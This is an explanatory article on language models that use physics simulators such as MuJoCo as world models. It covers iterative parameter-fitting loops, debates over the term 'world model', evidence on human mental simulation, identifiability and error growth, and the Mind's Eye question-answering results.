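# Language models that use physics simulators as world models

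## How a language model and a physics simulator work together

A language model can use a physics simulator as a world model, to predict the result of an action before anyone carries it out. The language model writes a short program that describes some objects and the forces on them, and the simulator computes how the objects would move. The language model then reads the result and either gives an answer or changes the program and tries again. Since 2022, researchers have used this method to answer physics questions, estimate the friction of objects in a video, plan the movements of robot arms and set up engineering calculations of fluid flow.

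Combining the two is useful because a language model can estimate the properties of objects and a simulator can calculate how they move. The model's training text contains a great deal about wine glasses, ice and rubber, so the model can make a sensible guess at how slippery each one is. The simulator has no such general knowledge and needs a number for every property, but from those numbers it can compute motion through collisions that nobody could work out by hand.

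### What each of the two computes

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words or symbols come next. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, adding each new piece to the text so far. Language models learn "the statistical structure of text" (World Labs, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, 2026). That text includes physics textbooks and program code, so the same model can state the law of friction and write a working scene file for a simulator. A vision-language model also takes images as input. By default, neither kind of model retains anything from one request to the next. *SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023), an early experiment in which a language model and a simulator interact repeatedly, describes language models as inherently stateless. Simulation results must therefore go into the prompt, the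 text that the model receives as input.

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is software that computes how objects with given properties move under given forces. MuJoCo and PyBullet appear most often in this research. The engine tracks a state, which in MuJoCo consists mainly of the positions and velocities of all bodies, plus the internal activation of some motors. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation gives the physics as a differential equation, dx/dt = f(t, x, u), where x is the state, t is time and u is the control inputs, such as motor commands. A computer cannot follow continuous time, so the engine advances in small, fixed time steps. At each step it works out which objects are touching, what forces act and what accelerations follow, and then updates the state. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, uses a time step of 0.005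 seconds, so one simulated second takes 200 steps.

Parameters are numbers that normally stay constant while the state changes, such as mass, friction, gravity and restitution (the share of its speed that an object keeps in a bounce). In *Mundo* (2026), a system that generates video from simulated scenes, each scene program describes a full scene. It declares every object with its bounding box, category, mass, friction and restitution, then schedules applied forces, initial velocities, scripted motions and any changes to gravity along a timeline.

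Contact is the difficult part of the simulation. A ball in free flight follows a formula, but when a box lands on a table, the engine has to find forces at every touching point at once that respect friction and keep the surfaces from passing through each other. According to MuJoCo's own overview, the usual mathematical statement of this problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in general. MuJoCo instead solves an easier problem, a convex optimisation that allows contacts to be slightly soft. Its *Computation* chapter describes this approach as unique to MuJoCo. Two engines with the same masses and friction values can therefore produce different results for the same collision. Runs within MuJoCo are deterministic, so if a language model changes only one number, any change in the outcome is due to that number.

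A world model is anything that predicts the next state of a world from its present state and an action:

next state = f(state, action; parameters)

A physics simulator fits this form. *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot planner and writes its simulator as s_t = SIM(s_{t−1}, a_t; θ), where θ covers the objects' shapes, initial poses and mechanical properties. A rollout is one run of f from a starting state through a sequence of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the action among the properties that separate a world model from a generic predictor, because only a model that takes actions as input can be used to work out what would have happened if a car had turned left instead of right. The survey also notes that a world model need not be a perfect simulator, and the formula does not require f to be accurate.

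### Propose, run, compare, revise

The repeated exchange between the two has the following steps.

1. The prompt sets out the task, gives an observation to reproduce or a goal to reach, and shows the commands that the simulator accepts. The language model writes a program, or a few numbers that slot into an existing one.
2. The simulator executes the program and produces a rollout.
3. A comparison follows. If the aim is to reproduce an observation, ordinary code can measure the reconstruction error, the distance between the simulated motion and the observed one. If the aim is a goal, a check decides whether the rollout reached it.
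4. The program and its error, or the rollout itself, go into the prompt beneath the earlier attempts.
5. The language model writes a revised program, and the exchange returns to step 2. It stops when the result is good enough or when the iteration budget, the permitted number of rounds, runs out.

*LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024) presents the loop as an algorithm in nearly this form. Memery and colleagues add a stage in which the language model generates a critique of its own reasoning after receiving the simulation results, and they allow five rounds.

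The loop's reliability depends heavily on how it compares the simulated result with the goal. A distance in metres leaves little room for interpretation. In SIMPACT, by contrast, a vision-language model uses the final simulated image and the object positions to judge whether the plan has worked, so a wrong judgement can end the loop on a plan that fails.

A program can also run without error messages and still be wrong. Coding agents are language models that write, run and edit programs, and *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) reports on their use with OpenFOAM, a fluid-flow simulator. The agents easily repaired missing files and faulty syntax, because these problems appeared in the error log. A person still had to catch mistakes that produced no error message. A friction coefficient that is half what it should be is one such mistake. The simulation finishes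 normally, and only a comparison with something outside the program reveals the mistake.

### A sliding block

Suppose that somebody pushes a block off along a level table at 2 m/s and it stops after 0.51 m. The friction coefficient μ is unknown. Friction exerts a force μmg on a block of mass m, where g is 9.81 m/s², and the block stops when friction has used up its kinetic energy:

½mv² = μmgd, and therefore d = v²/(2μg)

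The language model first guesses μ = 0.2, a reasonable value for smooth wood. The simulated block slides 4/(2 × 0.2 × 9.81) = 1.02 m, twice as far as it should. The prompt now contains the guess of 0.2 and the error of 0.51 m. Distance varies inversely with friction, so the model doubles its guess to 0.4, and the next run gives 0.51 m.

The simulator calculates the block's motion step by step, without using the formula for d. With a time step of 0.005 seconds and μ = 0.4, it reduces the block's speed by about 0.02 m/s at each step, and the block comes to rest after about 102 steps. With a simple scheme that updates speed before position, the block stops at about 0.505 m, half a centimetre short of the exact answer. Shorter steps reduce this error but require more computing. This is one reason the loop needs a tolerance above zero.

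Predicting the sliding distance from the friction is the forward problem, and inferring the friction from the distance is the inverse problem. The simulator solves only the forward problem, so the inverse problem requires a search. A general-purpose search method would have only an unlabelled number and a score to work with, which is called black-box optimisation. Cherian and colleagues have the language model write programs partly because it can use the name in a line such as "sliding_friction = 0.4" to work out what the number means, and therefore whether to raise or lower it when an object slides too far.

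The mass cancels out of the formula, so a 100-gram block and a 10-kilogram block stop at the same place, and no number of rounds will show which of them was on the table. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the observations fit more than one value of the parameter. If the launch speed were also unknown, the friction could not be determined either, since 2 m/s with μ = 0.4 and 1 m/s with μ = 0.1 both give 0.51 m. Measuring the stopping time would distinguish these two cases, because the faster block stops after 0.51 seconds and the slower one after 1.02. A simulation can therefore match the observations perfectly and still have the wrong parameters.

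The simulator becomes useful when no simple formula exists; for a single block, a pocket calculator is enough. Memery and colleagues asked language models to choose a launch height and speed so that a ball's third bounce lands within 1 m of a point 50 m away. This is a textbook exercise on flat ground, but on ground shaped like a sine wave the ball can hit a slope and bounce backwards, and a small change in launch height or speed can move the third bounce a long way.

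### Variants of the loop

The language model can supply things other than a friction coefficient. In Mind's Eye (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the model receives a physics question, and code generated from that question sets up a scene in MuJoCo. The simulation's outcome is then added to the model's input before it answers. In SIMPACT, the model supplies the actions of a robot arm.

A language model can also write the simulator's laws. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from an engine that handles rigid bodies and has a language model add code for whatever is missing, such as glue that hardens or wind from a fan. WorldCoder, described in the survey *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), goes further by having the model write an environment's rules as a Python program and update it while interacting with the environment. Such a program is called a code world model.

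Two other uses are closer to engineering. Robots often learn by trial and error in simulation, guided by a reward function that scores their behaviour. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes and improves that function. In *Foam-Agent 2.0* (2025), language models write the input files for OpenFOAM, read any errors, and correct the files until the run succeeds or they reach the user's limit on attempts.

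| What the language model supplies | What comes back | One pass or many | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scene | The simulated outcome, from which the model gives an answer | One | Mind's Eye, by Liu and colleagues |
| Parameters | An error: the distance between simulated and observed motion | Many, up to 30 | LLMPhy, by Cherian and colleagues |
| The laws themselves | Mismatches between predicted and recorded observations | Many | EMPIRIC, by Liang and colleagues |
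| Actions | A rollout, as images and object positions | Many, up to a limit | SIMPACT, by Liu and colleagues |
| Rewards | A score for the behaviour that training produced | Many | Eureka, in the account of Chan and colleagues |
| Solver inputs | Error messages from the run | Many, up to a limit | *Foam-Agent 2.0* |

The second column probably matters more than it seems to, because a single score can show which of two attempts was better but, as *Agentic Artifact Creation* points out, cannot by itself identify what to repair. A rollout may show the language model where an attempt went wrong, for example that the bottle began to tip when the gripper touched its neck. However, including a rollout makes the prompt longer, and the model has to interpret what the rollout shows.

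The simulator's role depends on the number of passes. Chan and colleagues call the simulator in Mind's Eye a "one-shot oracle", which the language model consults once to retrieve a fact. If the scene was set up wrongly, the answer is based on the wrong outcome. With several passes, the language model may detect the error if the comparison step reveals it.

The rows for rewards and solver inputs describe borderline cases of using a simulator as a world model. Eureka's language model uses the simulator mainly to train another system, and the one in Foam-Agent 2.0 prepares a calculation for an engineer. Neither language model needs the simulator's prediction to decide what to do in the world.

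### A model of the world, or the world of a test

In this research, the same software often serves as both a world model and a test environment, sometimes within one experiment. A simulator used as a world model represents something else and can do so inaccurately. When it is the test environment, it is the world for the length of the test, because the agent acts and is scored there.

Liang and colleagues write F for the true behaviour of the environment, which the agent cannot inspect, and F̂ for the simulator that the agent edits and runs. In their simulated experiments, PyBullet computes both. For example, when hardened glue joins two blocks, lifting one block under F also lifts the other. The agent's first F̂ contains no glue and predicts that the second block stays behind, and this false prediction prompts the agent to add glue to its model. Every step in F counts against a budget of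 10,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the task, but the agent can run F̂ without using any of that budget.

PhysMent uses a simulator only as the test environment. The language model applies forces, reads positions and advances the clock through 26 commands, and PhysMent checks its answer against the internal state of the MuJoCo engine. MuJoCo's behavior therefore counts as correct even where it differs from real physics. If its soft contacts let a block creep slightly down a slope, the correct answer is that the block moves.

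A good score shows less when one engine serves as both world model and test, because the two share the same approximations of contact and the agent's model gets that part right automatically. The agent only has to discover what the experimenters deliberately left out. Such a test can show that an agent finds missing laws or unknown parameters, but it provides little evidence about the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between an action's result in a simulator and its result on a real machine. Testing that requires a reference outside the software. *D-World* (2026), for example, uses measurements of a real robot to revise the simulated scene's parameters.

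The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between invented worlds and digital twins. An invented world only has to serve its task, so developers keep it if it looks plausible and robots learn something useful in it. A digital twin copies a particular real scene, so it should match recordings of that scene. The survey finds that developers check twins mostly for appearance and geometry, and that agreement with recorded behaviour remains rare. This is a problem for a language model that relies on the twin to predict motion, because a block with the right shape and colour can still have the wrong friction.

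### Competing uses of "world model"

World Labs, a company that builds software for generating three-dimensional environments, traces the term "world model" back to 1943, when Kenneth Craik suggested that people think by trying things out on a small mental copy of the world. Its essay sorts current systems by what they output, using the standard picture of an agent whose actions change the state of a world it observes only partially.

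A renderer outputs observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. Video generators are renderers, and so is Google's Genie 3, which produces an explorable scene frame by frame. A simulator, such as MuJoCo or PyBullet, outputs state, meaning the geometry, physics and dynamics that other programs can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal, and outputs an action. World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of the three, though it may be biased because its own product, Marble, exports collision meshes for physics engines.

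Researchers disagree about whether planners count as world models. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) say in *From World Models to World Action Models* that a world model is not by itself a policy, the part of a system that chooses actions, and that it needs a separate planning or control mechanism to complete a task. World Labs counts vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, as planners and therefore as world models. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) classes them primarily as policies. If planners are excluded, the simulator is the only world model in the loop above, and the language model is the planner.

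Not everyone counts a hand-written physics engine as a world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* restricts the term to learned or hybrid predictors. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) define world models as learning a probability distribution over next states, and measure them against traditional simulators. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly. Their category of "physical state model" covers systems that represent the world through poses, velocities, contacts, masses and friction coefficients, and that may compute the next state with a physics-based simulator.

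There is a deeper disagreement about what a world model should be good at. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of the term, understanding and predicting, and argues that understanding should come first for the physical world. A physics engine on its own only predicts. It will simulate any scene it is given, including one with the wrong friction, so the language model and the loop around it have to infer the right scene from partial observations.

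## Arguments from theory and from human physical reasoning

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) compare Craik's idea that minds run small-scale models to the way engineers calculate how a bridge might fail before anyone builds it. They turn his idea into a program that they can test against people's judgements.

Much of the theoretical case for giving a language model a separate simulator comes from research on human physical reasoning. People seem to have separate faculties for language and physical prediction, with the first passing descriptions to the second, so the same division might work well in a machine. This argument assumes that people reason about objects by simulating them and that human reasoning is a good guide to designing machines. Either assumption could be false independently of the other.

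### Block towers and noisy simulation

Battaglia and colleagues call the proposed faculty an "intuitive physics engine". It simulates a scene in short steps, as a computer physics engine does, but runs several times from slightly different starting scenes because eyesight gives only rough positions. Its mechanics are only as accurate as everyday life requires.

To test the idea, the researchers compared the output of an ordinary simulator, the Open Dynamics Engine, with human ratings. Thirteen people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. To get the model's predictions, the researchers displaced the blocks at random with a standard deviation σ, added small random forces of size φ, ran the engine many times and averaged the share of blocks that fell. The model fit best when σ was a fifth of a block's shorter side and φ was about the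 strength of a light tap, and its predictions then had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings.

The same engine without noise, given the exact position of every block, reached only 0.64. This noise-free engine supplied the correct answers for the experiment, yet people agreed with it on just 66% of judgements. For example, one tower stands in the exact simulation, but almost any slightly displaced copy of it collapses. People rated it among the least stable towers, as the noisy model predicted.

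A model with two adjustable numbers can fit a single set of ratings fairly easily, so the later experiments matter more than the first. The researchers kept σ and φ unchanged and asked ten people in which direction each tower would fall. The average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. They then made some blocks ten times as heavy as others and marked the difference by colour. A model that used the masses correlated with people's ratings at 0.80, against 0.63 for one that ignored the difference in mass. In the last experiment, people imagined a bump to a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The researchers raised φ to match the bump. When people did not know the bump's direction, the model correlated with their judgments at 0.89, against 0.68 for a version that ignored the obstacles fixed to the table's edges. Combinations of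 simple geometric features, such as tower height, consistently predicted people's answers less well than the engine did.

The variation in people's answers suggested that each judgement drew on only about three to seven simulated runs. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone building a machine that works the same way, since a rough question apparently needs very few runs.

Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, compare the mental engine to the physics engines in video games. Game programmers simplify the physics so that it runs fast enough to play, and the mind might take similar shortcuts for the same reason. They use the comparison to explain several illusions about physics and to unify findings about infants, whose expectations of objects are rich but incomplete and partly wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* entry describes a proposed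 two-stage process in which the mind turns an image into objects with positions in space, then advances those objects step by step. The block-tower model covers only the second stage. Its positions came from the files that generated the towers, with noise added, so the experiments don't show how a person or a machine gets from a picture or a sentence to a scene that an engine can run.

### Scenes from video and from sentences

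Before large language models, researchers filled this gap in other ways. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) works from real videos and images. It represents each object by its mass, position, three-dimensional shape and friction, and finds the hidden values by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a search that proposes random changes and tends to keep those that explain the data better. A physics engine simulates each proposal. Newer systems use the same loop of proposing, running and comparing, but with a language model in place of the random search.

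*Situational Grounding within Multimodal Simulations* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2019) describes VoxWorld, a platform that turns commands such as "put the spoon in the mug" into simulations in the Unity game engine. In this example, the spoon is lying flat and the mug opens upwards, so the program has to turn the spoon first, or it would pass through the mug's sides. "Slide the block across the table" gives neither a speed nor a direction, so VoxWorld chooses such values at random. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy generated several versions of each event and had people choose the one that best matched the description, which gave them data on what a typical slide looks like. *Neurosymbolic AI for Situated Language Understanding* (Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky, 2020) points out that a person can think about a rolling ball without knowing its speed, but a simulation will not run until every variable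 has a value.

A language model can supply many of those values. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose using it to translate each sentence into a statement in a probabilistic programming language. A program in such a language draws unknown quantities at random and finds which draws agree with the stated facts. In their physical example, a red object is to the left of a blue one on a table. They wrote the scene program and a small physics engine themselves. The program draws each object's mass, and the force of a push on the red object, from a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The objects are either both balls or both blocks, and blocks have more friction.

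Suppose that somebody now says that the red ball is pushed forcefully to the right and that the blue ball is not very heavy, and asks how fast the blue ball will move after the collision. The language model has the scene program in its prompt, along with a few examples of translated sentences. It turns the two statements into conditions and the question into a query, and has to choose sensible thresholds for "forcefully" and "not very heavy". With thresholds of 7 and 4, chosen here for illustration, the translation amounts to this:

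- condition: push on the red ball > 7
- condition: mass of the blue ball < 4
- query: speed of the blue ball after the collision

The simplest way to answer is to sample many scenes, discard those that break a condition and simulate the rest. About one scene in eleven remains. In one of these, the red ball might have a mass of 5 and receive a push of 8, while the blue ball has a mass of 3. The push, less friction, acts for a single time step of half a second and gives the red ball a speed of (8 − 0.49)/5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Friction slows it to 0.60 by the time the balls touch. Under the collision rule, the blue ball then moves off at 2 × 5 × 0.60/(5 + 3), or about 0.75. Other remaining scenes give other speeds, and the answer is the distribution of all these speeds. Mind's Eye gives its language model the outcome of a simulated scene but does not account for vague words in this way.

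Wong and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and report no success rate over a set of test questions. They describe their engine as almost the simplest possible. The paper is more useful for its argument that language and world modelling belong in separate components. Infants have expectations about objects before they can speak, and brain studies have found a network for processing sentences that is separate from those behind other kinds of thought. Wong and colleagues add that the language models of the time could solve a problem and then fail on a trivially altered version of it.

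Whether that last point holds depends on the models available at the time. Wong and colleagues themselves note the opposing view that a language model good enough at predicting text would have to build an internal model of everything the text is about. If so, a separate simulator might be unnecessary for many questions, but it would still have practical advantages. The answers about a simulated scene agree with each other because they all come from the same objects and numbers, and anyone can open the program to check what mass was used.

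### Reasoning from partial knowledge

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus made the most thorough case against relying on simulation. They argue that simulation works well when the task is prediction, the starting state is completely known, a good theory exists, and the scales of time and space are not extreme. Many everyday problems fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

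The rule that things in a closed container stay there settles some physical questions immediately, whatever the container's shape and contents. Anyone can tell that an eel in a closed fish tank will stay in it, but a simulation would need a model of how eels swim and would have to try all the ways this one might move. By the same rule, if an airline loses a locked suitcase and it turns up intact three days later, the shirt packed in it will still be inside. Nobody knows what happened to the suitcase, so there are no events to simulate.

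A simulator can handle unknown quantities by sampling them, as Battaglia and colleagues did with the positions of their blocks. Davis and Marcus see several problems with this. Positions and lengths have natural probability distributions, but the set of all possible shapes does not. Sampling can also miss an unlikely but serious outcome, such as a tool falling from a scaffold onto the person below.

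Perhaps their best example is a nut on a bolt. Someone who sees one can infer that removing the nut will take more than half a turn and fewer than fifty. But a program that draws nuts and bolts separately at random will never find a pair that fits. It has to generate the two together, which already requires an understanding of how threads work. In the two-ball example, one scene in eleven met the conditions, but here none would. Davis and Marcus note that this difficulty is central to probabilistic programming languages such as Church, which Wong and colleagues later used, and they doubt that the existing techniques will carry over to complicated geometry. They also question whether ignorance should be turned into a probability at all, since not knowing what an object is differs from knowing that it is one of six equally likely things.

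Incomplete information is one of twelve difficulties on their list. Some concern the physics, since engineering has no good models of much of what household knives, graters and scissors do. Others concern wasted computation. If a block drops onto one tower, an engine will keep recalculating the forces in a second tower some distance away, although any onlooker can see that nothing there will change. Sometimes the most useful information is non-physical, as when a pitcher's known accuracy predicts where a baseball will go better than a simulation based on a rough estimate of its speed and angle.

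Davis and Marcus suggest a mixture of methods in place of simulation. Qualitative reasoning works with directions of change. For example, a person can predict that heat will flow from a hotter object to a colder one touching it until their temperatures match, without knowing either temperature. Comparisons don't require exact values either, since the heavier of two objects is harder to lift whatever they weigh. The mixture also includes analogy and rules about when a theory applies, such as treating wooden blocks as perfectly rigid for a child's game but not for architecture. Davis and Marcus admit that programs based on such rules have had only limited success in practice.

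Davis and Marcus object mainly to reasoners that rely on simulation alone, whereas a language model can say that the eel stays in the tank without running a simulation. They also insist that setting up a simulation and interpreting its output require a different kind of physical reasoning. When a language model uses a simulator, it has to do this reasoning itself. It must decide whether to treat a string as a fixed length, a flexible curve or something that might snap, leave out irrelevant details, and notice when the result is absurd. The objection is therefore weaker against combining a language model with a simulator than against expecting the simulator to do most of the reasoning. It also gives a reason to expect simulators to help with some physics questions and to be useless or harmful for others.

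### People who do not behave like an engine

A companion paper, *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015), collects experiments in which people's answers do not look like the output of any reasonable physics engine. In one, Smith, Battaglia and Vul asked people what happens to a swinging pendulum bob when someone cuts the string. People did very badly when they had to draw the bob's path, often getting even its general shape wrong, but were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch it. The physics is identical in the two tasks, so a correct engine in the head should help with both.

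People also make systematic errors about balance beams. This is a problem for the block-tower model, because a balance beam is a kind of tower and Davis and Marcus report that misjudged positions cannot explain the errors. Gyroscopes pose a similar problem, because the engine that Battaglia and colleagues used can simulate one, but people can hardly believe how a gyroscope behaves even while they are holding it.

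In other experiments, people do better than the simulation account predicts. Smith and colleagues showed people a ball bouncing around a table and asked which of two targets it would reach first. On most layouts, a noisy simulation matched how people's guesses changed over time. But when the walls made the answer certain, people gave it much earlier than the model did, presumably because they saw that the route to the other target was closed and didn't need to follow the ball.

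Not all of this older research counts against simulation. Schwartz asked people whether a narrow glass or a wide one has to tilt further before it pours, if both are the same height and filled to the same level. The correct answer is the narrow glass. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong, while people who imagined tilting them did much better. Mental simulation seems to have helped, but people did not always use it.

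Battaglia and colleagues defend the engine by arguing that the famous errors come mostly from explicit reasoning about very simple systems, and that most subjects typically answered correctly even in those studies. They add that judgements become much more accurate when people watch or handle something concrete, and allow that people may fall back on rules of thumb when a simulation would take too much time and precision. The review *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* makes a similar argument about the common belief that an object leaving a curved track keeps curving. It attributes such errors to the demands of the experiments, or to habits that serve people well in practice.

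These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the theory. If people use the engine for some problems and rules for others, someone has to specify in advance which method people use for which problems. Until then, as Davis and Marcus put it, the theory makes no testable general predictions.

It is still unclear whether people predict physical events by simulating them mentally. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations, but suggests that sufficiently general rules could produce the same predictions. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied on a quick and rather inflexible mapping from what they saw to what they did. Accuracy data alone may never settle the question. For the cut pendulum, a formula and a step-by-step simulation give the same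 landing point, so only a measure such as response time could distinguish them.

Researchers who accept mental simulation also disagree among themselves. Balaban and Ullman distinguish simulating a scene from picturing it in the mind's eye. They point to people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will but often rotate shapes mentally about as well as others do. In *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, Luo, Gao and Deng (2025) reply that such people may still have detailed perceptual representations without being conscious of them. They conclude that a machine is unlikely to manage with a coarse, abstract description of a scene, such as a scene file with a box, a mass and a friction value for each object, and they call robot control based only on a physics engine brittle. Their argument rests on an analogy with the brain, however, and robot trials can test the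 conclusion more directly.

The human experiments show machine builders that a few rough simulations can reproduce a wide range of everyday human judgements, but they cannot establish that a machine needs a simulator. Resemblance to people is also the wrong standard for a robot. The noisy model fits human ratings so well partly because it reproduces human mistakes. A robot that knew exactly where the blocks were would get better predictions from the noise-free engine, even though that engine's predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.64.

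### Identifiability and the growth of errors

Two further limits are mathematical and apply to both people and machines. One is that an inverse problem may not have a unique solution. If f(θ) is what an observer sees when a parameter has the value θ, the parameter is identifiable when f(θ₁) = f(θ₂) only for θ₁ = θ₂. The sliding block's mass is not identifiable, and neither is the mass of a coasting ball in the small engine that Wong and colleagues wrote. With their friction value of 0.01, the ball loses 0.098 units of speed per second whether its mass is 1 or 100.

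A collision reveals more. When a ball of mass m₁ and speed v hits a resting ball of mass m₂, their rule gives the second ball a speed of

v₂ = 2m₁v/(m₁ + m₂)

An observer who measures the speeds of two colliding balls can work out the ratio of their masses. Doubling both masses would leave the speeds unchanged, so the collision cannot reveal either individual mass. Finding that requires applying a known force and measuring the acceleration. More or sharper footage of the same coasting ball would not help. This is the main theoretical reason to let a reasoner act on a scene as well as watch it, because a well-chosen push can distinguish between explanations that fit the passive observations equally well.

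Two values can also be nearly indistinguishable without being exactly so. Battaglia and colleagues found that nearby combinations of σ and φ fitted people's ratings about equally well, because blurring the positions of blocks and imagining small nudges have similar effects on a tower. In their experiment with heavy and light blocks, a mass ratio of 8 fitted best, but the true ratio of 10 did almost as well. The ratings are therefore much stronger evidence that people allow for uncertainty than they are for any exact amount of it.

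An unidentified parameter does not always matter. Any mass gives the right answer when predicting where the same block will stop on the same table, but a wrong mass could make the plan fail if a robot arm has to lift the block.

The other limit concerns prediction. For a sliding block, a friction value that is 1% too high makes the predicted distance about 1% too short, which is harmless. Collisions can be far less forgiving. If each collision multiplies an error by k, then after n collisions an initial error δ₀ has become

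δₙ = kⁿδ₀

If each bounce of a ball between round posts multiplies the error in its position by five, an error of 0.01 mm grows to about 31 mm after five bounces. Predicting one more bounce with the same accuracy requires a starting measurement five times as precise, and two more require one 25 times as precise, so better instruments soon stop helping. Dice are the standard example of this sensitivity, and Davis and Marcus note that the outcome of a real throw is extremely hard to predict even from precisely specified starting conditions.

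The simulator also introduces its own errors. A compact disc dropped from one metre onto another hits it at about 4.5 m/s. Davis and Marcus calculate that an engine that checks for overlaps only at each time step can miss this collision if its steps are longer than about a third of a millisecond. With 5-millisecond steps, the disc would move more than 22 mm per step, many times its thickness.

Simulations can also be wrong because their input is too perfect. Boeing and Bräunl tested seven physics engines by dropping three spheres exactly on top of one another, and all seven predicted that the spheres would stack. Real spheres are never aligned that exactly, but in the formula an initial offset of zero stays zero however many times it is multiplied.

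Running the simulation from many slightly different starting points fixes this fault, and is how the noisy model identified the delicate tower as precarious. The runs give a probability that the tower falls, which is often all anyone wants to know, but they don't predict where each block will end up. Varying the inputs also cannot expose an error that every run shares. In another comparison by Boeing and Bräunl, three accepted methods of simulating fluids produced radically different paths for the same underwater robot.

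Error growth makes the inverse problem harder too. When a tiny change in friction sends a ball in a new direction, a nearly correct value can produce a larger reconstruction error than a badly wrong one. A language model that sees only those errors then has little basis for deciding whether to raise or lower its next guess.

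## Question answering with and without a simulator

A direct way to measure what a simulator contributes is to ask a language model the same physics questions twice, once on its own and once with the outcome of a simulation in its prompt. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the added text, but the model may only have copied that text rather than reasoned about it.

### Mind's Eye and the UTOPIA questions

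Liu, Wei and colleagues at Google ran an early test of this kind in *Mind's Eye* (2022), using a set of questions called UTOPIA. The questions cover six scenes from school physics: pulling objects, friction, free fall, horizontal throws, elastic collisions and slopes. They are divided into 39 sub-tasks of 100 questions each, according to which quantities are given and which are asked for. In one question, Amy pulls two sleds with the same force and no friction, and the model has to say whether the heavier or the lighter sled accelerates more. The questions compare quantities without giving their values, so that a model couldn't score well just by putting numbers into a formula.

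MuJoCo needs numbers, which a separate, smaller language model supplies by turning each question into a scene file. This model has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 200,000 pairs of questions and code, which the researchers generated from a template for each sub-task. It sets the larger of two quantities to 10 and the smaller to 1, so the heavier sled, X, gets a mass of 10 and sled Y a mass of 1. If, for example, a force of 10 newtons acts on each sled, a = F/m gives 1 m/s² for X and 10 m/s² for Y. Another program reads these accelerations from the simulation and fills in a ready-made sentence to state that X's acceleration will be smaller than Y's. This sentence goes into the main model's prompt after the word "Hints".

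Liu and colleagues tested the models with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (few-shot). InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

| Model and number of weights | Zero-shot, alone | Zero-shot, with simulator | Few-shot, alone | Few-shot, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 15.1% | 29.8% | 36.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 24.0% | 51.9% | 38.2% | 84.2% |
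| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 50.3% | 84.3% | 68.6% | 99.1% |

The best-known results are average gains across the six scenes of 27.9 percentage points zero-shot and 46.0 few-shot for one model, the large GPT-3. Liu and colleagues also report average gains of 18.4 and 34.2 points across models ranging from 340 million to 540 billion weights. These averages are lower because small models benefited less. The 1.3-billion-weight model, for example, gained only 10.3 points few-shot.

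They also report that this small model with a simulator scored 29.8%, about the same as the 29% scored by a model more than 100 times its size without one. The larger model was the large GPT-3 with an added instruction to think step by step, and it scored 24.0% without that instruction. Both 29.8% and 29% are below the roughly 33% that random guessing would get if the possible answers are X, Y and no difference. The zero-shot scores therefore probably depend partly on whether a model gives a usable answer. The few-shot comparison is more convincing, since the small model with a simulator scored 46.7% and the large one alone scored 38.2%.

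### How much the hint gives away

In the sled example, the hint is nearly the answer, and the main model only has to work out that if X accelerates less, Y accelerates more. MuJoCo also produced the answer key, so a correctly written scene always leads to a correct hint. InstructGPT's score of 99.1% suggests that the scenes were almost always correct, which isn't surprising, since the training pairs and the test questions came from the same 39 sub-tasks. Replacing the scene-writing model with one a fifth of its size lowered the large GPT-3's few-shot score by only 2.1 points.

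Liu and colleagues tested how much the hint mattered by corrupting it. When the hint described the wrong quantity, such as acceleration in a question about velocity, the large GPT-3's few-shot score fell from 84.2% to 54.3%. When the hint was false, with "smaller" in place of "greater", the score fell to 39.6%, close to the 38.2% without any simulator. Removing the word "Hints" made almost no difference. The experiment supports their conclusion that correct simulation results are crucial, but it does not show that the results must come from a simulator, because a correct sentence from a textbook would presumably have worked as well.

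A model that always copied the hint should have scored close to zero when the hints were false. GPT-3 may sometimes have relied on its own knowledge, or some hints may have stayed true because swapping "greater" and "smaller" does not change a hint that two quantities are equal.

Another experiment tested a 62-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar scenes. After training on the pulling questions, it answered 70% of them correctly but only 24% of those about horizontal throws. Without that training but with the simulator, it performed about equally well across scenes. However, the scene-writing model had trained on templates for all six scenes, so only the main model was new to them.

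Mind's Eye shows that a system can go from question to simulation to answer automatically, and that the language models of 2022 could use a correct statement about physics that they could not produce themselves. It is only weak evidence that those models could set up a simulation of an unfamiliar situation or interpret a complicated result.

### What newer models can do unaided

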